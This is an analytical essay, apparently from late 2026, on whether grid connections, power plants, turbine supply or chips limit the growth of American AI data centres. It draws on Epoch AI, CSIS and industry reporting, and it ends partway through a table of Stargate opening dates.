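Suppose a city has 400 MW of power plants and one line that can bring in 600 MW from the countryside, which has another 1,000 MW of plants. On the hottest afternoon, the city uses 1,000 MW. The city's plants are at full output and the line is full, while 400 MW of plants in the countryside sit idle.

A company now wants to build a 200 MW data centre in the city. The utility has to refuse or make it wait, even though 400 MW of generating capacity is idle. Another power plant in the countryside would not help. The utility could serve the company with a larger line or a 200 MW plant inside the city. It would need no new equipment if the company agreed to switch off on the hottest afternoons. The company could also build the data centre in the countryside.

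Chips can wait for power while plants run below capacity mainly because transmission lines fill up, which happens at many points on real grids. Grid operators call this congestion. When a line is full, they have to run expensive plants near the customers instead of cheaper ones further away. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) puts the cost of congestion and similar inefficiencies in the United States at $11.5 billion in 2023, up 45 percent in a year.

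The example also shows that people can disagree about whether a place is short of generation or of connections because they draw its boundary differently. The region has enough plants but the city does not, and either a plant or a line would solve the city's problem.

### From request to switch-on

To connect a large data centre, a developer first asks the local utility for power. The utility's engineers add the data centre to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They then work out which upgrades would prevent this and what they would cost. If the developer accepts, the two sign an agreement and construction begins.

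After that, work proceeds in several places at once. The utility strengthens its lines, and someone builds a substation at the site, where large transformers reduce the high voltage of the transmission lines. Electricians fit smaller transformers and switchgear near the servers, while the developer puts up the building and installs the cooling. Finally, in a step called energising, the utility tests the equipment and turns on the supply, often in stages.

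| Step | Would a new power plant shorten it? |
|---|---|
| Load study | Only if the region is short of capacity at peak. A new plant also needs a study of its own |
| Grid upgrades | Only if the plant is on the data centre's side of the overloaded line |
| Substation | No |
| Transformers and switchgear | No. The plant needs its own and may compete for the same factories' output |
| Building and cooling | No. The plant may compete for the same electricians |
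| Energising | Only if the utility is limiting the supply for lack of capacity |

Grid work usually takes longest. In the territory of Dominion Energy, the utility that serves most of Northern Virginia's data centres, connecting a large customer typically took three to four years in total even before the recent delays, according to Axios (2024). Building is often quicker, but not everywhere, and a nearby power plant would not make up for a shortage of electricians. According to Infobae, AWS infrastructure executive Prashant Kalyanaraman told his staff that skilled plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers, who would stay for the two or three years the projects took.

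A single missing transformer or set of switchgear can leave hundreds of millions of dollars of chips idle at a site that has everything else it needs. Manufacturers generally build large transformers to order, so a developer whose transformer is late or arrives damaged cannot buy a replacement off the shelf. From outside, the site looks the same as one that has no electricity.

New power plants also wait for the grid. Among those that signed a connection agreement in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. The median time from request to operation was 55 months, which suggests that building the grid upgrades and the plant takes most of another two years. Data centres have a separate queue, though people sometimes quote these figures for them. Gas plants must also wait for turbines. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that a gas plant can take as little as a year to build,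 but that a developer ordering turbines then was unlikely to have the plant running before 2030. So even where a new plant would help, it would come too late for chips that are in a warehouse now.

The steps overlap, so the one that finishes last sets the switch-on date. If the building takes two and a half years and the grid connection takes five, finishing the building six months sooner gains nothing, while each month saved on the connection brings that date a month closer. Once the connection takes less than two and a half years, only finishing the building sooner helps.

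Companies order chips to match the power connections they expect, so a long wait does not by itself leave chips in storage. Chips pile up when an opening date slips after the order, for example when a site due to open in June has to wait until December for its switchgear. The number of stored chips therefore measures how badly companies misjudged their opening dates. It is a much weaker guide to how much computing they would have built if connections had been quick.

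### Seven years in Northern Virginia

The best-known figure for a data centre's wait for power is seven years. CSIS cited it in a March 2025 paper as evidence that electricity was the binding constraint on American AI, writing that data centres in Northern Virginia "now face electricity supply wait times up to 7 years". The figure comes from a letter that Dominion sent in the summer of 2024. Large connections had usually taken three to four years, and the company expected them to take one to three years longer, so the full range was four to seven years.

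The letter also contained two conditions that the CSIS paper leaves out. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the longer wait applied only to sites of more than 100 MW and did not affect projects that Dominion had already evaluated. The first condition makes little difference for AI, since the largest new campuses are far above 100 MW. The second matters more because hardly any of the sites that were ready for racks in 2026 can have faced the longer wait. A developer that applied in August 2024 would be connected between 2028 and 2031. The seven-year wait therefore limits how much computing companies will be able to run around 2030, but it does not explain the chips in storage today.

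Dominion's queue has grown since. According to States Newsroom's *New state law mandates review of Dominion’s load forecasting* (2026), the company had given connection dates to projects totalling 25 GW by April 2026, and requests for tens of gigawatts more had no date. Blackwell (2026), the director of Dominion's data centre business, told the grid operator PJM that data centres in Dominion's territory drew 4 GW at the 2025 peak. The projects with dates would add about six times that much demand if developers built all of them and used all the power they requested, which they almost never do.

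Dominion studies the remaining requests about ten at a time and allows each project at most 300 MW, so a 1 GW campus would presumably have to go through the process four times. Each batch can contain at most about 3 GW. If a batch took a year, Dominion would need 15 years to get through 45 GW. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Virginia's regulators that the queue could take up to 15 years to clear.

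The coalition and Google blame part of the delay on how Dominion runs the queue. They say Dominion treats serious projects the same as speculative ones and has no good way to weed out duplicates. Dominion replies that studying requests in batches protects the grid while the company builds new lines, and keeps it from building for customers who never arrive. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, but they are arguing about transmission lines and paperwork, and neither, as reported, bases its case on a lack of power plants.

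### Whether the shortage is of connections or of plants

CSIS thinks the country lacks power plants. It says there is effectively no spare capacity nationally, and that every new gigawatt of data centre demand needs a matching gigawatt of dependable capacity in the same region. American plants' nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 GW, but much of the growth was in wind and solar, while coal plants closed. CSIS counted each type of plant at the share of its capacity that PJM considers dependable, which was 84 percent for coal, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. By that measure, total capacity had not grown since 2010 and may have fallen.

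CSIS calls this a rough adjustment, and it is very rough for solar. NERC expected new solar panels to supply 54 percent of their capacity at the summer peak of 2026, four times PJM's share. PJM's figure is low partly because PJM worries about winter mornings, when panels produce little. The figure suits Virginia much better than Arizona. CSIS's conclusion also assumes that data centres never switch off at peak, and it is hard to reconcile with NERC's finding that every region had enough capacity for a normal summer in 2026. The conclusion looks more accurate in PJM, where the last two capacity auctions fell more than 6 GW short.

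Works in Progress argues the opposite, that America has the electricity but cannot get it to the data centres. The article makes the same case as Gillett, with many of the same figures, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

Its most convincing point is that withdrawals delay the projects behind them in the queue. Most grid operators study requests in the order they arrive and assume that earlier projects will go ahead. Suppose a first developer agrees to pay $60 million for a stronger line. The operator then assumes the line exists when it studies a second developer's project, and finds that the project needs no upgrades. If the first developer withdraws, the line won't be built, and the operator has to study the second project again. The second developer may now face the $60 million bill and withdraw too, so the third project has to be studied again. This happens often, because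 developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests they have made since 2000. In one extreme case, a 242 MW wind farm's share of upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started operating.

Grid operators have begun to study requests in groups, so that one withdrawal does less damage, and to ask for larger deposits. Works in Progress proposes going further by auctioning places in a fast-track group. A developer with a customer and a permit would bid more than one with only land, so operators wouldn't have to guess which projects were further along. This should help AI companies in particular, since they lose so much from waiting. But it would disadvantage customers who can't bid as much, and Works in Progress says little about whether the public would accept that.

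The argument's weakness is that most of its evidence concerns power plants, and a slow queue for plants leads to a shortage of generation. Works in Progress itself reports that suppliers in PJM paid $14.7 billion for capacity in one auction, up from $2.2 billion the year before, and that the bill would have been 63 percent lower if 30 percent of the renewable projects in PJM's queue had been connected. That estimate may be optimistic, since many of those projects would have failed for other reasons. But if it is roughly right, PJM is short of plants because plants could not connect. Whatever the cause, a data centre developer who cannot get power in PJM in 2028 will be facing a real shortage of generation.

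The two accounts therefore overlap more than they seem to. CSIS also wants faster approval of transmission lines into Northern Virginia, and its main measure of the problem is how long a site waits for power, which could be long because of too few plants or a slow queue. They differ most on what to do first. CSIS's account implies that building plants matters as much as fixing the queue, while Works in Progress's implies that developers will build the plants on their own once the queue moves. Experience in Texas supports the second view. The state connects plants quickly by letting them join before all the upgrades are finished and limiting their output when lines are full. But turbine makers' order backlogs now limit how fast anyone can build a gas plant, and a better queue would not change that.

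### When officials and towns refuse

Some delays are regulatory. In August 2026, according to Data Center World, Texas governor Greg Abbott directed the state's utility commission and ERCOT, the grid operator, to audit every data centre project seeking a grid connection before it could proceed. As described, this is a pause in grid approvals, although some news reports called it a moratorium on construction. Projects that already have a connection, or do not want one, would therefore seem to be unaffected.

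The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 49.8 GW of projects at risk, or about 20 percent of the American total. That implies a national pipeline of around 250 GW, which is far more than companies will build. Smith and colleagues' central forecast implies about 79 GW of new connections from 2027 through 2030. If the same proportion of the Texas projects is real, the pause affects about 16 GW:

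49.8 × (79 ÷ 250) = 15.7 GW

This is still a lot, but the pause delays those projects and won't necessarily cancel them. BloombergNEF put the potential cost at more than $8 billion by early 2027, or about $160 million per gigawatt. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, so developers with real customers have good reason to wait. The audit might even help them by removing speculative requests from a queue of about 474 GW, much as Google wants Dominion to do in Virginia. That will depend on how long the audit takes and how strict it is.

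Local opposition is harder to measure, because a developer that expects to lose a zoning vote may never apply. It is serious enough that Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns fighting its data centres, according to a TechSpot headline. Opposition can also stop the transmission lines that a data centre needs. CSIS notes that PJM, the grid operator, had approved several transmission projects to bring power to Northern Virginia, but that state rules on where lines can go held up many of them.

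More power plants could help overcome these refusals only indirectly, if people object because they expect data centres to raise their bills or cause blackouts. Virginia's regulators have tried to address the worry about bills by ordering Dominion to charge data centres for the transmission costs they cause instead of spreading those costs across households. This makes data centres more expensive without delaying their connection, and AI companies would usually prefer higher costs to a delay.

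### How many idle chips are waiting for a power plant

Probably few of the chips that sat idle in 2026 were idle because of a shortage of power plants. PJM's reserve margin that summer was well above its requirement, and Texas had enough capacity for normal conditions. Existing plants in either place could have supplied a finished site in nearly every hour of the year if its substation, lines and equipment had been ready.

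A developer may still be waiting for generation while plants have output to spare, because a utility may refuse a connection in 2026 if it expects to be short of capacity in 2028. This may be happening in PJM, which has already failed to buy enough capacity for the two years from June 2027. But Dominion, Nadella and Kalyanaraman all described problems other than a lack of power plants. Dominion told its regulators about limits on its network, Nadella complained about a lack of finished buildings near power, and Kalyanaraman was worried about plumbers and electricians.

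The remaining idle chips are much harder to divide between late grid connections, missing equipment, unfinished buildings and ordinary time in a warehouse. Companies rarely say which site a stored rack is for, and a single site can be late for several reasons. Singh counts all four of these causes, as well as poor system design, as possible reasons for "dark GPUs", so using the total number of dark GPUs to measure the power shortage will overstate it.

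The largest published estimate of the power shortage has the same weakness. Morgan Stanley expects American data centre developers to be 32 GW short through 2028, or 34 percent of what they need, which implies a need for 94 GW and a supply of 62 GW. The gap is sensitive to the demand forecast. If developers needed 10 percent less power, it would shrink by nearly 30 percent, to 23 GW. The estimate also does not show how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of generation. Companies will not buy chips that need 32 GW of power and then store them for years.

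A shortage of power plants could explain more of the idle chips later in the decade. Amazon's two million additional GPUs would need up to 5.5 GW if they came in racks like today's, and its competitors are expanding too. If much of that demand arrives in PJM after June 2027 and cannot be switched off at peak times, some of those chips will have to wait for new plants to be built.

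## Can AI companies pay their way around the grid?

A company with enough money can often pay its way around the grid. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran much of its Memphis data centre for months on its own gas turbines. Electricity costs so little compared with chips that even expensive power is worth buying. But the whole industry cannot do this at once, because there are too few turbines. GE Vernova, one of the three large makers of gas turbines, is already taking reservations for 2031, so for the next few years paying more will mostly change which companies get turbines and add few to the total supply.

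### Epoch AI's argument of December 2025

Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI make the fullest case for paying more. They were answering a popular claim that China will win the AI race because it builds power plants faster than the United States.

Ho and his colleagues wrote that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in current frontier data centres, so a company that can afford the chips will pay extra for electricity. Even if electricity prices tripled, chips would still cost far more. The researchers then assumed that American AI would need 100 GW by 2030, a deliberately high figure, and looked for ways to supply it.

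| Source of power | Epoch AI's estimate | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Over 200 GW of turbines by 2030 | Adds up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy |
| Solar | 40 GW over five years | Takes 40 GW of new panels a year and divides by five, since panels produce little or nothing for much of the day |
| Flexible demand | 76 to 126 GW | Uses the Duke University study of data centres that cut their draw at peak |
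| Geothermal | Perhaps 40 GW by 2035 | Assumes that new drilling methods succeed commercially |

They concluded that power shortages would add "months — but not years" to construction.

The gas estimate needs the most correction because it covers customers worldwide. Under the plans Epoch AI cites, GE Vernova would build about 112 GW of turbines from 2026 to 2030 and Siemens Energy about 134 GW. American customers provided about 40 percent of GE Vernova's revenue in 2024 and 20 percent of Siemens Energy's. If they received the same shares of the turbines, the United States would get about 72 GW. Epoch AI notes that grid planners count on only about 80 percent of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand, which leaves 57 GW.

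Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and smaller makers would add to that. But utilities also want turbines to replace coal plants and power factories, and a turbine that leaves the factory in 2030 will not produce electricity until later. American data centres may add 40 to 80 GW of peak demand from 2027 through 2030. Gas could meet much of this demand only if data centres got most of the country's turbines.

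### Electricity's share of the cost

The claim about cost has held up well. In 2026 Epoch AI published a cost model of a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned by a hyperscaler and supplied by the grid. Owning and running it costs $8.5 billion a year, counting the purchase price of the equipment spread over its life. The model assumes that the equipment runs at 71 percent of its rated power on average, that cooling and losses add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $83.40 per megawatt-hour:

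1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 million MWh a year

At that price, electricity costs $591 million, or 7 percent of the total. Servers account for 60 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about $5.1 billion a year, or nearly nine times the electricity bill, so "roughly ten times" was a fair description.

If the price of electricity tripled, the site's total cost would rise by $1.2 billion a year, or 14 percent. A company with plenty of customers could absorb that. A cloud company that rents out the same chips as its competitors would find it harder, because it has to match their prices.

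Electricity's share of the cost also depends on how long the servers stay useful. Epoch AI calculates that the yearly cost would be about $13 billion if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Electricity would make up 4.5 percent of the first figure and 8.4 percent of the second.

### The cost of leaving chips idle

A simpler example shows what it is worth to get power early. A site that drew 1 GW all year would use 8.76 million MWh. The electricity would cost $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour and $1.31 billion at $150, a difference of $788 million. Suppose the site's chips cost $20 billion and last five years. Every year they spend switched off wastes $4 billion:

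$4 billion ÷ 8.76 million MWh = $457 per MWh

This excludes any lost revenue. If revenue from the chips would at least cover their cost, their owner would do better to pay $450 for electricity than to leave them off.

The $20 billion figure is realistic, since Epoch AI's model implies about $21 billion of servers for each gigawatt of computing equipment. The model also includes the cost of financing the servers, which raises the loss to about $580 per MWh, close to the $640 that an H100 owner could afford on the 2024 estimate.

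These figures apply to chips that a company has already bought. A company that expects a two-year wait for power can order the chips two years later. It then loses the profit it would have made in the meantime, which could be more or less than $4 billion a year. A company that expects to lose money on extra computing has no reason to hurry.

### Power made on site

Gillett reports that xAI could draw only 8 MW from the grid when its Memphis data centre, Colossus, opened in 2024. It installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting. The plan was to switch to grid power when the utility had upgraded its lines and keep the turbines for emergencies. By October 2025 the site was using the grid at quiet times and falling back on its own generation at peak, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

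xAI got this speed partly by taking risks that other companies might not. Epoch AI's December essay says that it rented gas generators, ran turbines before it had permits for them, and imported a gas plant from overseas. American clean air rules generally require a permit before a company builds a large source of pollution, so running first and applying later invites lawsuits and fines. It is also unpopular with the people who live nearby.

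There are four main ways to generate power at a data centre:

- **Small gas turbines**, many of them based on jet engines, are quicker to install than a combined-cycle plant but burn more fuel. Epoch AI's December essay gives 18 to 24 months from order to operation for smaller turbines and 36 to 48 months for a large combined-cycle plant.
- **Reciprocating engines** burn gas in cylinders, like a very large truck engine. Each produces only a few megawatts, so a site needs a great many, but one breakdown hardly matters. They need more maintenance than turbines, and their exhaust also needs a permit. Their main advantage now is that they come from different factories.
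- **Fuel cells** make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit much less of the pollution that causes smog, so air permits are easier to get, but they still emit carbon dioxide. They are expensive, and their working parts wear out after some years.
- **Solar panels with batteries** need no air permit, but they need a lot of land and usually a gas plant as backup for cloudy weeks.

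The table gives a rough cost for each option, for a site that draws 1 GW all year. The costs are based on a 20-year equipment life and a required return of 10 percent a year. Turbines and engines cost $3,000 per kilowatt, the Carlyle director's figure for a new gas plant, and fuel cells cost $4,000. The gas options include 10 to 30 percent spare equipment to cover breakdowns. Fuel costs are EIA's $24 per MWh for a typical gas plant, plus an allowance for pipeline delivery and less efficient machines. The solar option has 5 GW of panels at $1,000 per kilowatt, 14 GWh of batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour, and 1 GW of gas turbines as backup.

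| Option | Equipment | Fuel | Upkeep | Total per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | $52 | $40 | $8 | $100 |
| Reciprocating engines | $48 | $35 | $14 | $97 |
| Fuel cells | $59 | $30 | $20 | $109 |
| Solar, batteries and gas backup | $145 | $4 | $8 | $157 |

The equipment prices and upkeep costs are round assumptions rather than sellers' quotes, so a difference of $10 or so between two rows isn't meaningful. Sellers may offer lower prices and faster delivery, but their delivery dates often cover only the machine. The buyer must still arrange the permit, the gas pipeline and the wiring.

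All four options cost more than the $83 that Epoch AI assumes for the grid, but far less than the $457 lost when chips sit idle. So over 20 years, the extra cost of on-site power should not stop anyone from building an AI data centre.

Using turbines only until a grid connection arrives is more expensive. A 1 GW site would need about $3.9 billion of turbines, including spares. If the company sold them for half price after two years, the equipment would cost about $145 per MWh, and the total would be about $190. This is nearly $1 billion a year more than grid power, or 11 percent of the site's full yearly cost in Epoch AI's model. A company that had not yet bought its chips would gain if the two extra years of computing earned at least 11 percent more than their full cost. The loss on the turbines may be smaller while new ones are scarce, because used ones will sell for a good price. A company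 can also keep the turbines as backup, as xAI planned to do.

**Reliability.** On the grid, hundreds of other plants can cover for one that fails. An isolated site has to own spare machines. xAI's turbines totalled 422 MW, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 350 MW for Colossus. The power use of large groups of AI chips can also change by hundreds of megawatts, and an isolated site has to match every change with its own generators and batteries.

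Epoch AI cites a proposal for off-grid solar sites of 100 MW to 1 GW each, with some gas backup, which could together supply over 1,000 GW in the American Southwest. The proposal's estimate for building one is "around 2 years", but its schedule has one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction, a total of two to four years. According to Epoch AI, 1 GW of panels covers about 30 square kilometres. If each gigawatt of steady demand requires five gigawatts of panels, a 1 GW data centre would need 150 square kilometres, about two and a half times the area of Manhattan. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt data centre powered mainly by solar.

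Much more on-site power is on order than is running. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that some AI data centres had hundreds of megawatts of their own generation, and that no data centre planned at the time would have more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Gillett reports that 62 percent of data centres are considering off-grid power, but that doesn't commit them to building it.

By December 2026, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had ordered equipment from GE Vernova for a power plant and data centre in Ohio, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. The project would serve just under 8 GW of demand on a single site, nearly 19 times the capacity of xAI's turbines. GE Vernova has already collected more than half of the contract's value in cash, so the order is firmer than most announcements. But deliveries will not speed up until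 2028 and 2029, and in November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge after revising its equipment plans for data centre projects, including the one in Ohio.

### Turbine factories are booked for years

The three large turbine makers have about 85 percent of the market, according to Epoch AI's December essay. The production plans below come from the same essay.

| Maker | Planned production | Orders |
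|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW a year by 2026, 24 GW by 2028 | 116 GW in mid-2026, including reservations; over 130 GW expected by the end of the year |
| Siemens Energy | 17 GW in 2024, 22 GW a year in 2025–27, over 30 GW by 2028 | €164 billion for the whole company, including grid equipment and wind turbines |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Double its production over two years; Epoch AI found no figure in gigawatts | Not given |

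GE Vernova's gas turbine orders have grown much faster than its production. The company reported 62 GW of orders and reservations at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025), and had 83 GW at the end of that year. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) puts the total at 100 GW for March 2026 and 116 GW for June. At 24 GW a year, GE Vernova would need more than five years to build the 130 GW expected by the end of 2026.

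Turbine supply is the part of Epoch AI's argument that later events have weakened most. In December 2025, Epoch AI described GE Vernova's backlog as running into 2028. Seven months later, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031. A developer that orders a large turbine from the company now should expect to wait years, however much it can pay. Epoch AI's estimate of an 18 to 24 month wait for smaller turbines also predates the orders placed in 2026.

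Turbine orders are a better guide to demand than requests for grid connections, because they cost more to place. Reuters reports that GE Vernova expects to have 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, but only about 90 GW of that would be orders. The other 60 GW would be reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule, and some of those customers may never buy a turbine.

Siemens Energy also has a large order backlog, nearly four times its yearly revenue, according to dpa's *4,1 Milliarden Euro*. Orders in its gas division rose by 45.9 percent to €32.8 billion in the year to September 2026, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*. RTTNews' *Siemens Energy Gains On Strong Q4, Positive Outlook, Dividend Hike* (2026) puts the division's revenue in the last quarter at €4.2 billion. That is a yearly rate of about €17 billion, so customers have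 been ordering about twice as much as the division delivers.

More money does not bring more turbines quickly. The makers do not appear to be short of cash. Siemens Energy plans to spend up to €9 billion more on share buybacks by 2030. GE Vernova is paying $9 billion for Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage equipment, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger*. But building a new factory hall and training its workers take time, and few foundries can cast turbine blades, which have to survive extreme heat. Makers may also fear that demand will collapse after they expand, as it did after the building boom around 2000.

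Part of buyers' spending therefore goes into higher prices. GE Vernova's revenue rose by about 25 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its operating margin (earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, as a share of revenue) rose from 8.1 to 15.4 percent. dpa-AFX attributes the improvement partly to favourable prices and to the company being selective about which orders it accepts, though growth in maintenance work also helped.

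GE Vernova and Siemens Energy nevertheless plan to build, between them, at least 12 GW more turbine capacity in 2028 than in 2026. Even if every additional turbine went to American data centres, the increase would barely cover the low end of the 10 to 20 GW that those data centres may add to peak demand each year.

AI companies can also get turbines by outbidding other customers, as Epoch AI suggests, and this seems to be happening. Siemens Energy's orders from the United States rose by 70.8 percent to €27.7 billion, or 41 percent of its total orders. In 2024, the United States provided only about 20 percent of its revenue. These orders include grid equipment as well as turbines. If American customers got 40 percent of both companies' turbines through 2030, the United States would have about 79 GW of dependable new gas capacity instead of 57 GW.

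Outbidding others helps the AI industry less as its share of turbine orders grows. Total AI computing increases when an AI company takes a turbine from a utility in another country, but not when it takes one from another AI company. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that AI accounted for 65 percent of Siemens Energy's most recent orders. If that is typical of turbine makers, AI companies are now competing mainly with each other.

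Turbines also need fuel. A 1 GW site with small turbines would burn about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, which in most places would require a new pipeline. Pipelines need their own permits and construction crews, and many of the welders and electricians who could build the power plant are already working on other data centres.

### Building somewhere else

A company that cannot get power in Virginia can build in a state with shorter waits. This works well for inference, because distance adds very little delay. Light in a fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, according to Epoch AI, so answering a user 2,000 km away adds 20 milliseconds for the round trip. Users typically wait seconds for a chatbot to start its reply. Training is even less sensitive to where the users are. Companies mostly prefer existing data centre regions for the networks, workers and suppliers already there.

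Moving abroad can bring other risks. The Gulf states have cheap energy and want AI data centres. But in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it did not expect the crisis to derail the overall growth of AI computing. Companies also need American approval to export the best chips to some countries, and governments that buy AI services may want their data kept in their own country.

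### One training run at 23 sites

Moving a whole data centre does not help if no site can supply enough power for the largest training runs. In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out how a company could split a 10 GW run between 23 sites in the eastern United States. (Epoch AI wrote "a dozen sites" in its summary, but the design has 23.) Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable would join the sites in a ring.

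The design uses data parallelism, in which every site has a copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. Each site uses its part to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. The sites then exchange and combine their results, so every copy gets the same update. If the exchange is slow, expensive chips are idle much of the time.

Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and a run of 100 days. The run needs about 1.8 million updates, so each can take 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, the sites have to finish each exchange in about 250 milliseconds:

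- The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km.
- At 16 bits per parameter, the sites have to send about 1.15 million billion bits over each link. At 6 million billion bits per second, this takes about 190 milliseconds.

The total is just under 220 milliseconds, assuming that the chips sit idle during the exchange. In practice, some computation can overlap with it. A link of that speed would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million ($290 million for the cable and $120 million for the switches), compared with about $240 billion for the data centres and servers. Running a 10 GW cluster on turbines for two years while waiting for a grid connection would cost nearly $10 billion a year more than grid power, which is more than 20 times the cost of the network.

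Finding the power is harder than it looks from Epoch AI's list of plants. The listed plants have 10 GW of unused capacity in total, just enough for the design, but that figure is an average over the year. The largest entry, the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, has nearly 800 MW to spare because it produces only 2 percent of what it could. It runs mainly when local demand peaks, so it would have little left for a data centre next door on the hottest afternoons.

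Epoch AI acknowledges this and notes that a split training run can shift work between sites. If a 400 MW site had to switch off, the cluster would lose only 4 percent of its computing. But a single heat wave can cover much of the region between Illinois and Georgia, and many sites might then have to switch off together. Sites spread across the whole country would be safer but would need a longer network.

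Splitting the run would not necessarily avoid the wait for a grid connection either. Epoch AI says connection requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months, and even the smallest site in its design is 300 MW. Utilities may still prefer several sites of that size to one of 10 GW. If the AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can find a new customer for 300 MW much more easily and has less money tied up in new lines.

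Epoch AI concluded that developers would build sites of several gigawatts before relying on a network of distant sites. A network adds points of failure, makes training harder to manage, and means the company has to deal with permits and labour shortages in many places at once. A single site can also run any training method, including future ones that need far more communication between chips. Epoch AI is more doubtful about training over the ordinary internet on computers that many people own, and expects such projects to remain well short of frontier scale this decade.

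So far developers have done what Epoch AI expected. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five data centres of 1 GW or more were due to come online that year, each run by a different company, with xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis aiming to reach a gigawatt within 12 months. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year. This is slightly faster than the historical growth in the power needed for the largest training runs. The companies with the most money have therefore kept finding large enough sites, although these figures reveal little about how long smaller companies wait. The next few doublings will be harder to supply from the grid, because even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, less than SoftBank wants to use at its Ohio site.

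## Is electricity or something else the tighter limit on frontier compute?

Worldwide, AI chips and the memory inside them look like a tighter limit than electricity in late 2026. Electricity is the tighter limit at many American sites, while the AI laboratories with the best contracts may have enough chips and electricity for some time. The largest data centres have grown at a roughly steady pace since 2024, but the sites due to set records in 2028 are smaller than they would be if that pace continued.

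### The record for a single data centre

If electricity were holding back frontier computing, the largest AI data centres should be growing more slowly than before. Epoch AI tracks their IT power, the capacity available to chips, servers and network equipment, excluding cooling. It estimates most of the figures from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment.

| Date | Site setting the record | IT power |
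|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| Feb 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1, Memphis | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon (for Anthropic), New Carlisle, Indiana | 398 MW |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW |
| Oct 2026 (projected) | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Feb 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
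| Jan 2028 (projected) | Meta, Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 (projected) | New Carlisle | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (projected) | Microsoft, Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

The six records up to June 2026 fit growth of 2.3 times a year, or a doubling every ten months, with a 90 percent range of 8 to 13 months. Epoch AI published the projections in September 2026. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle at 1,037 MW in November, so the first projection appears to have held.

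The next record, in February 2027, would also be roughly on trend. The three records in 2028 would each have about half the power the trend predicts. When Epoch AI let the growth rate change partway through the series, the rate fell from 2.3x to 1.5x a year, and at 1.5x power doubles every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because there are so few data points and each is uncertain. A typical power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, and an opening date by six months.

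An unknown project could still beat the projections, but probably not by enough to restore the trend. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took about 29 months to go from land clearing to an estimated 824 MW. A site big enough to match the trend in May 2028 would need about 4.5 GW, so construction would almost certainly have started already and would be hard to hide.

Even a real slowdown in power growth would not slow computing by the same amount. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, compared with 2.3 times for power, so each megawatt supports about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. A slowdown could also have causes other than electricity. Companies may prefer several medium-sized sites to one enormous site, or they may be unable to get enough chips to fill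 it.

Spending has not slowed either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly the $155.1 billion Epoch had projected. If the trend continues, spending would reach about $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Spending is a less reliable measure than power, because some of the increase pays for more expensive memory.

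### Announced and actual opening dates

Delays at named sites are another way to look for a shortage. OpenAI's Stargate programme is a good case because its partners announced dates and outsiders have followed the construction closely.

The announced dates in the table come from heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. The date for Abilene's third and fourth buildings comes from permits cited in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres and power projects. Most of the outcomes come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *OpenAI Stargate* (both 2026).

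| Project | Announced | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, buildings 1 and 2 | "Live" on 30 September 2025 | Building 1 fully running in September, building 2 in December 2025 |
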